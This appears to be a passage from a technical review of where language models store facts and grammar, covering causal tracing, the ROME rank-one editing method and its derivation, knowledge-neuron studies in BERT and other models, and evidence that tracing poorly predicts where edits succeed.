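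Some facts also differ from the average pattern. For Windows Media Player, "Windows" was the important token, and the end of the name contributed little to the answer "Microsoft". For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the word "Electric" didn't matter. In these cases the model may be recalling something about Microsoft's or Mitsubishi's products in general.

Later work has found similar sites in other models, but at different depths. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules, such as formulas, instead of single facts. In GPT-J and three newer models, the last subject token again mattered most. In GPT-J, the effect peaked in layers 2 to 4 for formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule, but in layers 13 to 15 for instances of the same rule. According to *Moir* (2026), a study of editing methods, the effect peaks at layer 4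 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3, the peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. This training seems more likely to have changed when the model uses the facts than to have moved the facts themselves.

### The rank-one edit

Based on the tracing results, Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle MLP receives a vector representing the subject and adds stored properties of that subject. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. If so, changing one MLP should be enough to insert a new fact. Their method for doing this is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

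ROME changes only the neurons' writing vectors. If k is the list of the neurons' activations and W is the matrix whose columns are their writing vectors, then the MLP's output, the weighted sum from the first section, is Wk. Meng and colleagues treat all of k as the key and all of Wk as the value. They point out that this differs from the earlier view, in which each neuron has its own key and value.

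Suppose we want the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. The first step is to find k\*, the key for the subject. The experimenters put 50 short random texts in front of "Space Needle", record the activations at the last token of the name each time, and average them.

The second step is to find a value, v\*, that yields the new answer. Without changing any weights, the method replaces the MLP's output at that token with a trial vector and adjusts it until the model completes the prompt with "Paris". The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", to avoid altering the model's description of what the Space Needle is.

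In the third step, they look for a new matrix W′ that links the two, so that W′k\* = v\*, while disturbing the existing associations as little as possible. Put the existing keys in the columns of a matrix K and their values in the columns of V. If W is the best fit to them in the least-squares sense, it satisfies

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

Adding the condition W′k\* = v\* to the least-squares problem, by the standard method of Lagrange multipliers, gives

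W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

where Λ is a column of numbers still to be found. Write C for KKᵀ, which the experimenters estimate from a sample of Wikipedia text. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W′ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, and therefore

W′ = W + Λuᵀ, with u = C⁻¹k\*

Multiplying both sides by k\* and setting the result equal to v\* gives Λ:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (uᵀk\*)

The numerator is the difference between the output we want and the MLP's current output. The update adds this vector to every neuron's writing vector, scaled by that neuron's entry in u. The update is called "rank one" because all the changes are multiples of one vector, not because only one neuron changes. In GPT-2 XL, the matrix has 6,400 columns of 1,600 numbers each, and an edit generally changes all 10 million numbers a little.

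An edit can even change a fact without changing the neuron that held it. In the toy network from the first section, neuron A held the capital of Ireland. The three neurons' activations on the Ireland question are (2, 1, 0), which gives scores of 3 for Dublin and 1 for Paris. We want to swap these scores while preserving the answer to the France question, with activations (0, 1, 2), and the output for a text that mentions Ireland but doesn't ask for a capital, with activations (1, 0, 0). Building the matrix C from these three keys gives u = (0, 1, −0.5). The entry for A is zero because changing A would change the output for the text that only mentions Ireland. The update instead changes the writing vectors of neurons B and C, and the network now gives Paris as Ireland's capital with 61 per cent probability. Its output for the other two texts doesn't change.

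A successful ROME edit shows that an MLP layer can produce the new answer in response to the subject's name, but it provides no evidence that a few neurons stored the old one.

### How well the edit works

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements with paraphrases and questions about similar subjects. An edit succeeds on a prompt if the new answer becomes more likely than the old one. For similar subjects, the old answer should remain more likely. These are the results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL.

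| Method | New answer ahead | New answer ahead on paraphrases | Old answer ahead for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge-neuron edit | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Ordinary further training of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Ordinary training teaches the model the new answer, but the model then gives that answer for many other subjects too. ROME mostly avoids this. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as the inventor of the first vaccine, but its answer for the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, stayed the same.

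The knowledge-neuron edit barely works. This may be partly because Dai and colleagues designed it for BERT, a different kind of model. Still, the result means that the evidence from ROME can't be combined with the evidence for knowledge neurons as if both methods had found the same units.

The test is also lenient in some ways. Its paraphrases keep the subject's name unchanged, and ROME uses that name as its key. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that an edit works in only one direction, so changing what the model says about Seattle's iconic landmark would take a second edit. Niu and colleagues later showed that ROME edits often fail on reversed questions and synonyms.

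Meng and colleagues also applied ROME at different layers and tokens. On average, edits worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, and generalised best at layer 18, close to the layer where tracing had found the largest effect. They took this agreement as confirmation that the MLPs identified by tracing stored the facts.

### Three stages of recall

Tracing shows where clean information can restore an answer, but it leaves open how the model gets from the subject to the answer. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied this in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly. (Mor Geva also led the 2020 study of MLPs as key-value memories.)

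"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" (Geva et al., 2023) describes recall in three stages. For the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", MLPs in the early layers first enrich the vector at the end of "Beats Music" with many things associated with the company. Attention then passes the relation, "is owned by", to the last position. Finally, attention in the upper layers uses the relation to extract the right attribute, "Apple", from the enriched vector.

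Geva and colleagues inferred the order of these steps from attention knockout, in which they stopped the last position from attending to chosen words. They did this in nine neighbouring layers at a time for GPT-2 and five for GPT-J. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle to upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive the relation before the subject, and this order stayed the same when the researchers varied the word order.

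To examine the enrichment, the researchers converted the vector at the end of the subject into a ranking of vocabulary words. They then measured what share of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. In the upper layers this share approached 50 per cent. In GPT-2 it was only 4.1 per cent for the average of the subject's initial token vectors, so the model must add most of the associations during processing. Setting the outputs of ten early MLPs to zero at that position reduced the share by about 88 per cent, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30 per cent.

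This is the best evidence here that MLPs supply information about a subject, but the information seems less specific than a list of facts. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top words included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The measure only counts related words, so it doesn't show whether the vector represents how they relate to him.

To study the extraction stage, the researchers looked at what each layer added at the last position. The model's answer was the top word in at least one layer's attention output for 68.2 per cent of prompts, and in at least one layer's MLP output for 31.3 per cent. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the enriched subject vector, so attention isn't just copying the most prominent word. When the researchers fed the attention layers an early version of the subject vector, from before enrichment, the extraction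 rate fell by up to half.

Some facts may be stored in the attention weights. In 30.2 per cent of the extraction events in GPT-2, and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose weights link a token of the subject's name directly to the answer. In GPT-2 these links were spread over 150 heads, and the heads with the most links contained hundreds each. This conflicts with Dai and colleagues' assumption that attention only moves information.

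A search confined to the blank would therefore miss the enrichment in GPT models, though BERT, which reads in both directions, may work differently. The study has two weaknesses. Like the 2020 study, it converts internal vectors into words, a method that is least reliable in early layers. It also blocks attention in some layers, which doesn't remove information that earlier layers have already moved between positions.

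### Whether tracing predicts where to edit

Meng and colleagues compared tracing and editing using averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues asked whether the two agree for individual facts. If they do, and tracing finds that the Space Needle's location is stored in layer 17 and the Eiffel Tower's in layer 5, then editing layer 17 should work better for the Space Needle than for the Eiffel Tower.

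The researchers took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly and traced each one. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit in this model. They then used ROME to edit every fact at nine different layers. They scored each edit as the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved, so a score of 1 means the new answer became certain.

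At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

They also measured how much of the variance in edit success they could predict from the choice of layer, the tracing effect, or both.

| Task, method and score | Layer alone | Tracing alone | Both |
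|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer, ROME | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
| The same edits, scored on paraphrases | 27.9% | 0.1% | 30.3% |
| Erase the true answer, ROME | 85.7% | 1.9% | 85.8% |
| Force the true answer despite a noisy subject, further training of five layers | 63.4% | 10.0% | 66.6% |

Once the layer is known, tracing adds 0.1 percentage points to this score for ordinary edits. Hase and colleagues tried five versions of the task with four editing methods, and tracing added at most 3.2 points, in a version they designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible. Tracing was no more useful for 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers.

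Most of the 94.7 per cent of variance that the layer explains is probably the difference between the last layer and all the others, because ROME scored above 96 per cent on average at every other tested layer. These high scores also left little variation for tracing to predict. But that can't fully explain why tracing predicted so little, because success on paraphrases varied much more, and tracing still added only 2.4 points there.

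The best layer to edit also depends on the goal of the edit. Hase and colleagues found that editing later layers generally preserved the rest of the model's description of the subject better than editing early ones. The trend was mostly the opposite for their other scores.

### What a successful edit can show

A successful edit at a layer is evidence that the fact was stored there only if the edit would have been less likely to succeed had the fact been stored elsewhere. In GPT-J, the edit would have been about as likely to succeed either way. Similarly, in the radio example from the first section, someone could replace the news by feeding another signal into the loudspeaker wire, even though the wire doesn't store the news.

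Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. On their view, tracing shows where information about the fact is present during a run, while editing shows where an intervention can change the answer. They credit tracing with identifying the last subject token, which is also the best token to edit on average, and they don't conclude that tracing is wrong.

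Their result assumes that tracing locates facts correctly. If tracing puts a fact in the wrong layer, it will fail to predict edit success even if facts are easiest to edit where they are stored. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring such edits, traced the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording, and the Space Needle's to layer 18 or 14. These are only a few examples, but a stored fact shouldn't move when the question is reworded, so tracing may be unreliable. If tracing and editing point to different layers, we therefore can't tell which is wrong, and both may be.

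*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how an edit could work in the wrong place. Its simplest example is a network that copies its input to its output through three hidden units. If the input is 1, the units are (1, 0, 1), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. Only the third unit carries the input to the output, because the first has no effect on the output and the second, which could affect it, is always zero.

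Suppose an experimenter wants the network to behave as if the input were 5. Copying the third unit from a run with input 5 works. Copying along a direction that mixes the first two units equally also works, because it changes the units to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The experimenter might conclude that the first two units carry the input, although the patch has activated a path that the network never uses on its own.

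The paper reports the same result in GPT-2 Small, on the sentences about John and Mary from the first section. Patching the whole MLP in layer 8 did not push the model towards the other name. Patching a single direction in that MLP, found by optimisation, removed 46.7 per cent of the model's preference for the right name. When the researchers deleted the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output, the effect fell to 13.5 per cent. It should not have changed if the direction carried the information. The paper links this illusion to rank-one fact edits, which also rely on a vector found by optimisation. A ROME edit may therefore introduce the new answer by a path that plays little part in ordinary recall.

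*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about interventions on attention heads. Optimised changes to the outputs of randomly chosen heads worked about as well as changes to heads identified with a localisation method.

Editing experiments can still help locate facts, but only if they compare edits at different sites. An edit that succeeds at one site and fails at otherwise similar sites is evidence about the first site. ROME's better average results at the last subject token are evidence of this kind, but they compare positions in the prompt, and the MLP weights are the same at every position.

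### Whether localisation helps with editing and removal

Studies from 2026 mostly agree with Hase and colleagues that tracing is a poor way to choose a layer. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) used a refined version of ROME to edit facts at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. They compared the best layer for each fact, chosen with hindsight, with the single layer that worked best for a whole dataset. The single layer was usually almost as good. The gaps were largest on a dataset of Wikipedia biographies.

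| Layer chosen by | Edit accuracy, GPT-2 XL | Edit accuracy, Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each fact | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| One fixed layer for all facts | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Causal tracing | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Datta and colleagues read this as evidence that the knowledge relevant to editing is spread unevenly across layers. It could equally mean that some layers are convenient places to inject an answer, whatever the fact. The second reading fits better with Hase and colleagues' finding that the choice of layer matters much more for editing than the tracing result for the individual fact.

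The relation between tracing and editing also varies by model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in masked words throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the correlation between average tracing effects and edit success across layers was 0.98. In Dream, it was only 0.33, and edits kept working in layers where the tracing effect had already declined. Two other methods of locating facts agreed with tracing in both models, so the mismatch in Dream probably isn't due to a flaw specific to tracing.

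Many researchers still use tracing to choose layers. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), for example, edits layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B because the effects of freezing the MLPs and freezing attention differed most there. Choosing layers this way may well give good edits, but their success wouldn't independently confirm that the facts are in those layers.

Location could matter more for removing a fact than for overwriting one, since removal fails if any usable copy remains. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that methods like tracing tend to pick components that extract a fact, because these have a large effect on the output. Disabling them leaves the information in the residual stream, where someone could recover it another way. The paper instead targets the MLPs that first look up the fact, in line with the three-stage account, and argues that this makes both edits and removal more robust. Hase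 and colleagues' poor erasure results don't contradict this, since they tested locations found by tracing and mainly measured whether the answer became less likely on the original prompt.

Localisation methods are hard to test because nobody knows the true location of a fact in an ordinary model. If experimenters use an attribution method to decide which weights are correct, testing attribution against those weights is circular. *LACUNA* (2026) avoids this with a testbed in which experimenters choose where the knowledge will go before they train the model, so they can check whether an unlearning method changes the right weights. The testbed also lets them grade localisation methods, but a method that finds deliberately confined facts may do worse on facts that a model has learned without such constraints.

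Some newer methods have returned to editing individual neurons. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) compares one of these, FiNE, with ROME on LLaMA-2-13B. The two inserted the new fact about equally often (99.3 for FiNE and 98.7 for ROME). On two measures of how well other knowledge survived, FiNE scored 94.9 and 76.2, while ROME scored 48.0 and 46.5. The model's text was somewhat less fluent after FiNE's edits. An editor therefore doesn't need to change a whole matrix, and changing less of it can do much less damage. But the results don't show that the selected neurons had stored the old fact, because a smaller edit would probably disturb other facts less wherever it was made.

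## Neurons for grammar found by the same method

The search that Dai and colleagues designed requires a blank, a right answer and several sentences that share both, none of which is specific to facts. Niu and colleagues ran the same search on grammatical agreement, the rule that makes "those horses" correct and "that horses" wrong, and again found a few neurons. This weakens the original evidence for knowledge neurons, because the search can return a handful of neurons when no fact is involved. Niu and colleagues also tested whether ROME's edits carry over to reworded questions, and they concluded from both sets of results that MLPs don't store knowledge, a claim that is much harder to support.

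### Two neurons for singular and plural

BLiMP, a test of English grammar that Alex Warstadt and colleagues published in 2020, is made up of minimal pairs. The two sentences in a minimal pair differ in a single feature that makes one grammatical and the other not, as in "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". The test has 1,000 pairs for each of 67 grammatical patterns. A program generated the sentences, and English speakers checked them. A model passes on a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

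Some things are easier to test with grammar than with facts. A test that changes a model's answer for Canada's capital could use many different wrong cities, but "those horses" has an obvious wrong counterpart. The grammatical rule also determines which other phrases should behave the same way.

In their main experiment, Niu and colleagues used the BLiMP sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" comes before a noun. These sentences contain 283 different pairs, such as "those horses". They put each pair into all 1,000 sentence frames, blanked out the first word of the pair, and searched BERT for neurons that contributed to the right word across the frames. The frames replaced the different wordings used when searching for a fact's neurons. As in the 2022 version of the original study, the researchers adjusted the settings until two to five neurons were left.

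This table gives the share of combinations for which the search selected each of four neurons. (The researchers number BERT's layers from 0 to 11.)

| Neuron | this | that | these | those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2096 in layer 10 | 93% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| 1094 in layer 9 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 2339 in layer 9 | 33% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| 2686 in layer 11 | 0% | 81% | 0% | 0% |

The first neuron seems to be linked to singular words and the second to plural ones. Neuron 2686 seems to be linked only to the word "that". Neuron 2339 is linked to "this" and "these", which both indicate nearness but differ in number.

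The plural result is very clean, but the singular one is less so. A fuller list in the paper's appendix gives slightly different shares for the singular neuron, 88 and 81 per cent. It also includes neuron 1835 in layer 11, which the search selected for 92 per cent of the combinations with "this" and 90 per cent of those with "that". Niu and colleagues left this neuron out because it also scored highly for 3 per cent of the combinations with "these" and didn't separate singular from plural well. The researchers therefore chose the neurons for grammatical number partly by hand from the candidates the search produced.

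### What changes when the neurons are zero

The researchers then set each neuron to zero and measured the probability of 24 words that can come before a noun, most of which had not been used in the search. Zeroing the plural neuron lowered the probability of every plural word, including "two", "both", "several" and "various". It raised the probability of most singular words, such as "one" and "every", and had little effect on most words that can go with singular or plural nouns, such as "the" and "my". Zeroing the singular neuron had a weaker and roughly opposite effect. The search had therefore found a fairly general effect on grammatical number, not just on "these" and "those".

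But zeroing the plural neuron also made "scattered" significantly less likely. English grammar doesn't require a plural after "scattered" ("scattered rioting" is fine), although plurals are more common there. "Any", "all" and "unified" showed smaller shifts of the same kind. The adjectives "unique", "single" and "sole" were also affected, though a phrase like "sole breadwinners" is grammatical. Niu and colleagues therefore write on their conference poster that the two neurons "are not grammatical number KNs" (knowledge neurons). They think the neurons reflect which words tend to occur together.

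The results also fit a neuron that represents the idea of more than one thing, instead of tracking word frequencies. Such a neuron would favour "scattered" too, because the word usually describes several things. Nouns like "scissors" could help distinguish these possibilities, because they take "those" even when there is only one pair. A neuron for the grammatical plural should contribute as much to "those scissors" as to "those horses", while a neuron for the idea of several things should contribute less to "those scissors".

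One of the paper's lists for LLaMA-2, a newer model from Meta, has a better example of a pattern that cuts across grammar. The search selected neuron 5279 in layer 30 for singular nouns and also for plural verbs. In English, these are usually the forms without a final -s ("the horse", "the horses run"). The neuron is missing from the lists for singular nouns with irregular plurals, such as "mouse", where the -s makes no difference. It may simply favour words that don't end in -s. (It was also selected for "himself" over "herself", which this can't explain.)

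### Comparing grammar with facts

Niu and colleagues wanted to know whether the search localises grammar as strongly as it localises facts. They compared the number of neurons selected, the share of prompts in which a neuron had to appear, and a new measure that doesn't depend on either cut-off. For the new measure, they treat the attribution scores of all the neurons on one prompt as a vector, scale it to length 1, and place the vectors for n prompts side by side in a matrix. If σ₁ is the largest singular value of this matrix, then

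R² = (σ₁² − 1) / (n − 1)

The square of σ₁ measures how closely the vectors align. It is n if they are all parallel and 1 if they are all at right angles, so R² runs from 0 to 1. If every pair of vectors has the same cosine similarity c (a measure of overlap, here between 0 and 1), then σ₁² is 1 + (n − 1)c and R² is c.

R² therefore measures how consistent the scores are across prompts, which isn't quite the same as localisation. R² would be 1 even in the least localised case, where every neuron in BERT contributes equally on every prompt.

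Niu and colleagues emphasise the comparison in BERT, where agreement and facts score about the same. Their appendix also covers GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, where the scores are less similar. The table gives the range for each group, with the average in brackets. The facts come from ParaRel, with one score for each of 34 relations.

| Model | R² for agreement between determiner and noun | R² for factual relations |
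|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.55 to 0.67 (0.60) | 0.21 to 0.87 (0.52) |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 to 0.24 (0.18) | 0.27 to 0.76 (0.55) |
| LLaMA-2 | 0.24 to 0.48 (0.36) | 0.16 to 0.80 (0.46) |

In GPT-2, every kind of agreement scores below every factual relation. The task is different, because GPT-2 reads only from left to right and has to predict the noun from the determiner, so the result may be weak evidence about grammar itself. But the claim that grammar and facts are equally localised depends on the results from BERT.

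The neurons for agreement are also mostly in BERT's top layers, like those for facts. Niu and colleagues take this as evidence against an older view that BERT handles grammar in lower layers than meaning, and suggest that one mechanism may handle both grammar and facts. However, the search scores neurons only at the blank, so it could easily return top-layer neurons for any kind of word, even if grammar and facts shared no earlier processing.

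Niu and colleagues' causal tracing also suggests a difference between facts and grammar. Averaged over many facts, their results reproduced Meng and colleagues' pattern, in which MLPs matter early and attention matters late, though the MLPs also had a weaker late effect. The pattern was hard to see for grammatical agreement. For subject-verb agreement, the MLPs had their largest effect in layers 30 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, later than attention, which peaked around layer 25. They point out that many individual facts don't follow Meng and colleagues' pattern either.

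*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) later tested the idea of a shared mechanism more directly. The researchers looked for circuits, the smallest sets of connections between a model's components that are enough to perform a task. They studied five models on five tasks about the form of language, which includes grammar, and five about its use, which includes knowledge of the world. The circuits for form and use overlapped little, but so did the circuits for different form tasks. When the researchers used one task's circuit to perform another task, it did better if both tasks were about form or both were about use. This is some evidence that models use different mechanisms for grammar and facts.

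### Edits that rarely change the answer

Editing the number neurons changed the probabilities a lot but seldom changed which determiner BERT chose. On the sentences with "those horses", BERT chose the right determiner 100 per cent of the time before the edit and 94.8 per cent after it. On three variants of the task, with irregular plurals or an added adjective, accuracy fell by only 2.0 to 2.7 points.

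The sizes of the shifts explain why. Niu and colleagues divide each change in probability by the smaller of the two probabilities, before or after the edit. Their figure of −158 per cent for "those" means that its probability fell by a factor of 2.58, and +208 per cent for "that" means that its probability rose by a factor of 3.08. Together, these changes shift the odds between the two words by a factor of about 8. If BERT gave "those" 50 times the probability of "that" before the edit, it would still give it about 6 times the probability afterwards.

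The researchers acknowledge that the neurons are "spots with a high information concentration", but argue that the rest of the model determines the final output. This is a good argument against the claim that two neurons contain the rule. It doesn't establish which other parts of the model are responsible, and other MLP neurons could account for much of the remaining effect.

Agreement also survives much larger interventions in newer models. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied seven models and all 67 BLiMP patterns. Their units are the entries of the residual-stream vectors, not MLP neurons. For each pattern, they found the 1 per cent of units (768 in GPT-2 XL) whose activation differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Setting these to zero lowered accuracy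 on new sentences by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 for random units. The drop ranged from 0.76 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.91 in Google's Gemma. Hanna and colleagues warn that zeroing can harm a model by giving it activations it would never normally have, but when Kryvosheieva and colleagues substituted average activations instead, accuracy still fell more than it did for random units. Since removing hundreds of units often leaves grammar mostly intact, we should expect that editing one or two will rarely overturn a choice.

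For facts, Niu and colleagues cite figures from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, who used the knowledge-neuron method to give two larger models new answers. The models were GPT-J and T5-XL, a Google model with 3 billion weights. Reliability is the percentage of edits after which the model gives the new answer as its first choice. Yao and colleagues also measured how often the answers to unrelated questions stayed the same, which Niu and colleagues don't report. (ZsRE is a set of factual questions.)

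| Model | Facts | Reliability | Unrelated answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XL | ZsRE | 22.51% | 16.43% |
| GPT-J | ZsRE | 11.34% | 90.03% |
| T5-XL | CounterFact | 47.86% | 57.10% |
| GPT-J | CounterFact | 1.66% | 58.28% |

The 34.4 per cent that Dai and colleagues reported for BERT falls within this range. The method looks worse when the last column is considered alongside reliability. On ZsRE, the edits to T5-XL changed about 84 per cent of unrelated answers and produced the intended answer less than a quarter of the time. These results count against correcting facts by editing a few selected neurons. They are weaker evidence about where facts are stored, because a method can find the right neurons and then change them badly. Yao and colleagues note that the method does acceptably in smaller models.

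### Testing ROME with reversed questions and synonyms

ROME doesn't have this reliability problem. It changed the answer to the edited prompt in over 96 per cent of cases in each of Niu and colleagues' tests, so they looked at whether the change carried over to other prompts whose answers should change with it.

In one example, GPT-2 XL learns to complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completes the reversed prompt, "Rome is the capital of", with "Italy". In another, the model is edited to recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommends a dentist for "tooth pain" and for "odontalgia", the medical term.

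They also ran both tests on larger sets of facts. For the reversed questions, they used 937 facts about capitals, 234 worded as "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" and 703 as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa". For synonyms, they used 568 facts about people's fields of work. For instance, after changing the field of the Greek philosopher Anaxagoras from philosophy to linguistics, they checked whether the model was more likely to call him a linguist than a philosopher. The new answer only had to be more likely than the old one.

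| Model | Fact edited | Success on the edited prompt | Follow-up test | Success on the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Field of work | 99.82% | Synonym | 52.35% |
| GPT-2 XL | Ottawa is the capital of ___ | 96.37% | Reversed | 23.71% |
| GPT-2 XL | The capital of Canada is ___ | 99.79% | Reversed | 25.17% |
| LLaMA-2 | Field of work | 100% | Synonym | 58.36% |
| LLaMA-2 | Ottawa is the capital of ___ | 100% | Reversed | 33.40% |
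| LLaMA-2 | The capital of Canada is ___ | 100% | Reversed | 33.64% |

Other studies have found similar problems. In Yao and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, ROME scored 37.42 when they replaced the subject's name with an alias and 46.42 on reversed questions. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024) reports that accuracy after ROME edits fell from 99.9 per cent on direct prompts to 67.0 per cent on fill-in-the-blank prompts and 16.9 per cent on prompts that raised doubts about the new answer.

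The reversed test is harsher than it looks because the model must rank Canada above Italy after "Rome is the capital of", even though nobody edited the fact that Rome is the capital of Italy. A failure may only mean that the model still stores this other fact. The toothache result follows fairly directly from how ROME works, since its edit is tied to the vector for the subject's name, and "tooth pain" gives a different vector. The same explanation applies to an edit that made GPT-2 XL write "the authors … is". It carried over to other sentences about the authors but didn't change "the pilots … are".

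Some evidence also suggests that ROME changes more than an association between particular words. Yao and colleagues edited the university a person attended from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, then asked which city he had lived in as a student. On questions like this, which require another fact besides the edited one, GPT-J scored 50.91 after ROME edits.

Some of the brittleness comes from the editing method. In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, one modification to ROME raised accuracy on the doubting prompts from 16.9 to 75.5 per cent, though it lowered accuracy on the fill-in-the-blank prompts to 41.7. Yao and colleagues also tested a method that puts the new fact and some examples in the prompt without changing any weights. With this method, GPT-J scored 92.96 on reversed questions. So the model can use a new fact in both directions when the fact is in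 the prompt, but mostly not when ROME writes it into an MLP.

### Whether token patterns can be knowledge

Niu and colleagues' conclusion that MLPs hold only "token expression patterns" depends on a demanding standard for knowledge, under which someone who knows a fact can also state it in reverse and recognise it under other names. By this standard, an edit that fails these tests has changed only how the model continues certain strings of words.

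There is good reason to define "knowledge neuron" strictly. If the term covers any neuron that makes the right word more likely, it includes the one that makes "scattered" more likely before plurals, and calling something a knowledge neuron no longer means that it stores a fact. People who read that a model stores its knowledge in certain neurons will also expect that changing those neurons changes the model's answers about Canada, which mostly didn't happen in these experiments.

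But Niu and colleagues tested facts that ROME had inserted, not facts learned in training. In their examples, the unedited GPT-2 XL gives Ottawa as the capital of Canada and Canada as the country whose capital is Ottawa. It also recommends a dentist whether the complaint is called a toothache, tooth pain or odontalgia. So on these prompts the original facts pass the tests that the edits fail. This is good evidence that ROME doesn't reproduce what training produced, but not that training stored the facts outside the MLPs.

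A store of information also doesn't have to work in both directions. Neuron A in the toy network held Ireland's capital but didn't help answer the reversed question. A real model could store a fact in its MLPs twice, once for each direction. An edit to one entry would then fail the reversed test, even though both entries were in MLPs. This would still be a problem for the idea that each fact has one small set of neurons.

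Finding neurons for grammar doesn't show that facts are stored elsewhere, since the same memory could hold both. Models also learn facts from text, so a stored fact may appear in single neurons as a strong association, such as that between "capital of Canada" and "Ottawa". Whether to call that association knowledge then depends on how far it generalises, which is a matter of degree. Kryvosheieva and colleagues, who describe what models have as "grammatical knowledge", found that different kinds of agreement, such as "those horses" and "the horses run", share 15 to 23 per cent of their most responsive units, compared with 6 to 8 per cent for agreement and other patterns.

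Knowledge in the sense Niu and colleagues intend is probably a property of the whole model, so no group of neurons could have it alone. Their conclusion would then apply to attention as well as MLPs, but it would leave open which weights hold the information. Finding that out would require running the storage test from the first section on facts the model learned in training.

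## Whether one fact keeps the same neurons

If a model stores a fact in a few neurons, it should use those neurons however the question is worded. Dai and colleagues built this assumption into their method, which kept only neurons that scored highly for a large enough share of wordings. Any neuron that passes this filter is shared between wordings by design, so their results don't show how much the set of high-scoring neurons changes from one wording to the next.

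Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, dropped the filter and compared the neurons found with each wording separately. In their opening example, they stated a person's job with "has the position of" and then with "holds the position of". The two wordings gave largely the same pattern of neurons for Suleiman I, a shah of Persia, but different patterns for Christoph Ahlhaus, a German mayor.

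### Scoring the overlap

Each wording of a fact gives a list of high-scoring neurons. A strict measure of overlap would divide the number of neurons on every list by the number on any list. Chen and colleagues used a more lenient one:

CS = (neurons on at least two lists) / (neurons on at least one list)

If three wordings of a fact give the lists {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, E, F}, the strict score is 1/6, because only A is on all three. The lenient score is 2/6, because it also includes B, which is on two. One faulty list can't reduce the lenient score to zero, so it is a more favorable test of the knowledge-neuron thesis.

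The researchers scored 27,610 facts from ParaRel in three models and called those scoring below a cut-off unstable and the rest stable. They tried a fixed cut-off of 0.1 and one from Otsu's method, which finds the value that best divides a set of numbers into two groups. They also tried three attribution methods. The first was the one Dai and colleagues used. The second, Joseph Enguehard's sequential integrated gradients, blanks out the words of the prompt one at a time. The third, the group's own AMIG, measures a neuron's effect relative to its activation on a prompt of end-of-text markers instead of zero. The table gives the share of unstable facts.

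| Model | Cut-off | Dai and colleagues' method | Sequential | AMIG | Unstable by all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 | 44% | 46% | 47% | 42% |
| GPT-2 | Otsu (about 0.15) | 59% | 55% | 60% | 53% |
| LLaMA2-7b | 0.1 | 60% | 61% | 60% | 55% |
| LLaMA2-7b | Otsu (about 0.17) | 79% | 80% | 76% | 70% |
| LLaMA3-8b | 0.1 | 84% | 85% | 82% | 77% |
| LLaMA3-8b | Otsu (about 0.08) | 77% | 79% | 76% | 70% |

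Even the stable facts kept few of the same neurons when the wording changed. With the fixed cut-off, their average score was between 0.16 and 0.25, so at least three-quarters of the neurons listed for a typical stable fact appeared for only one wording.

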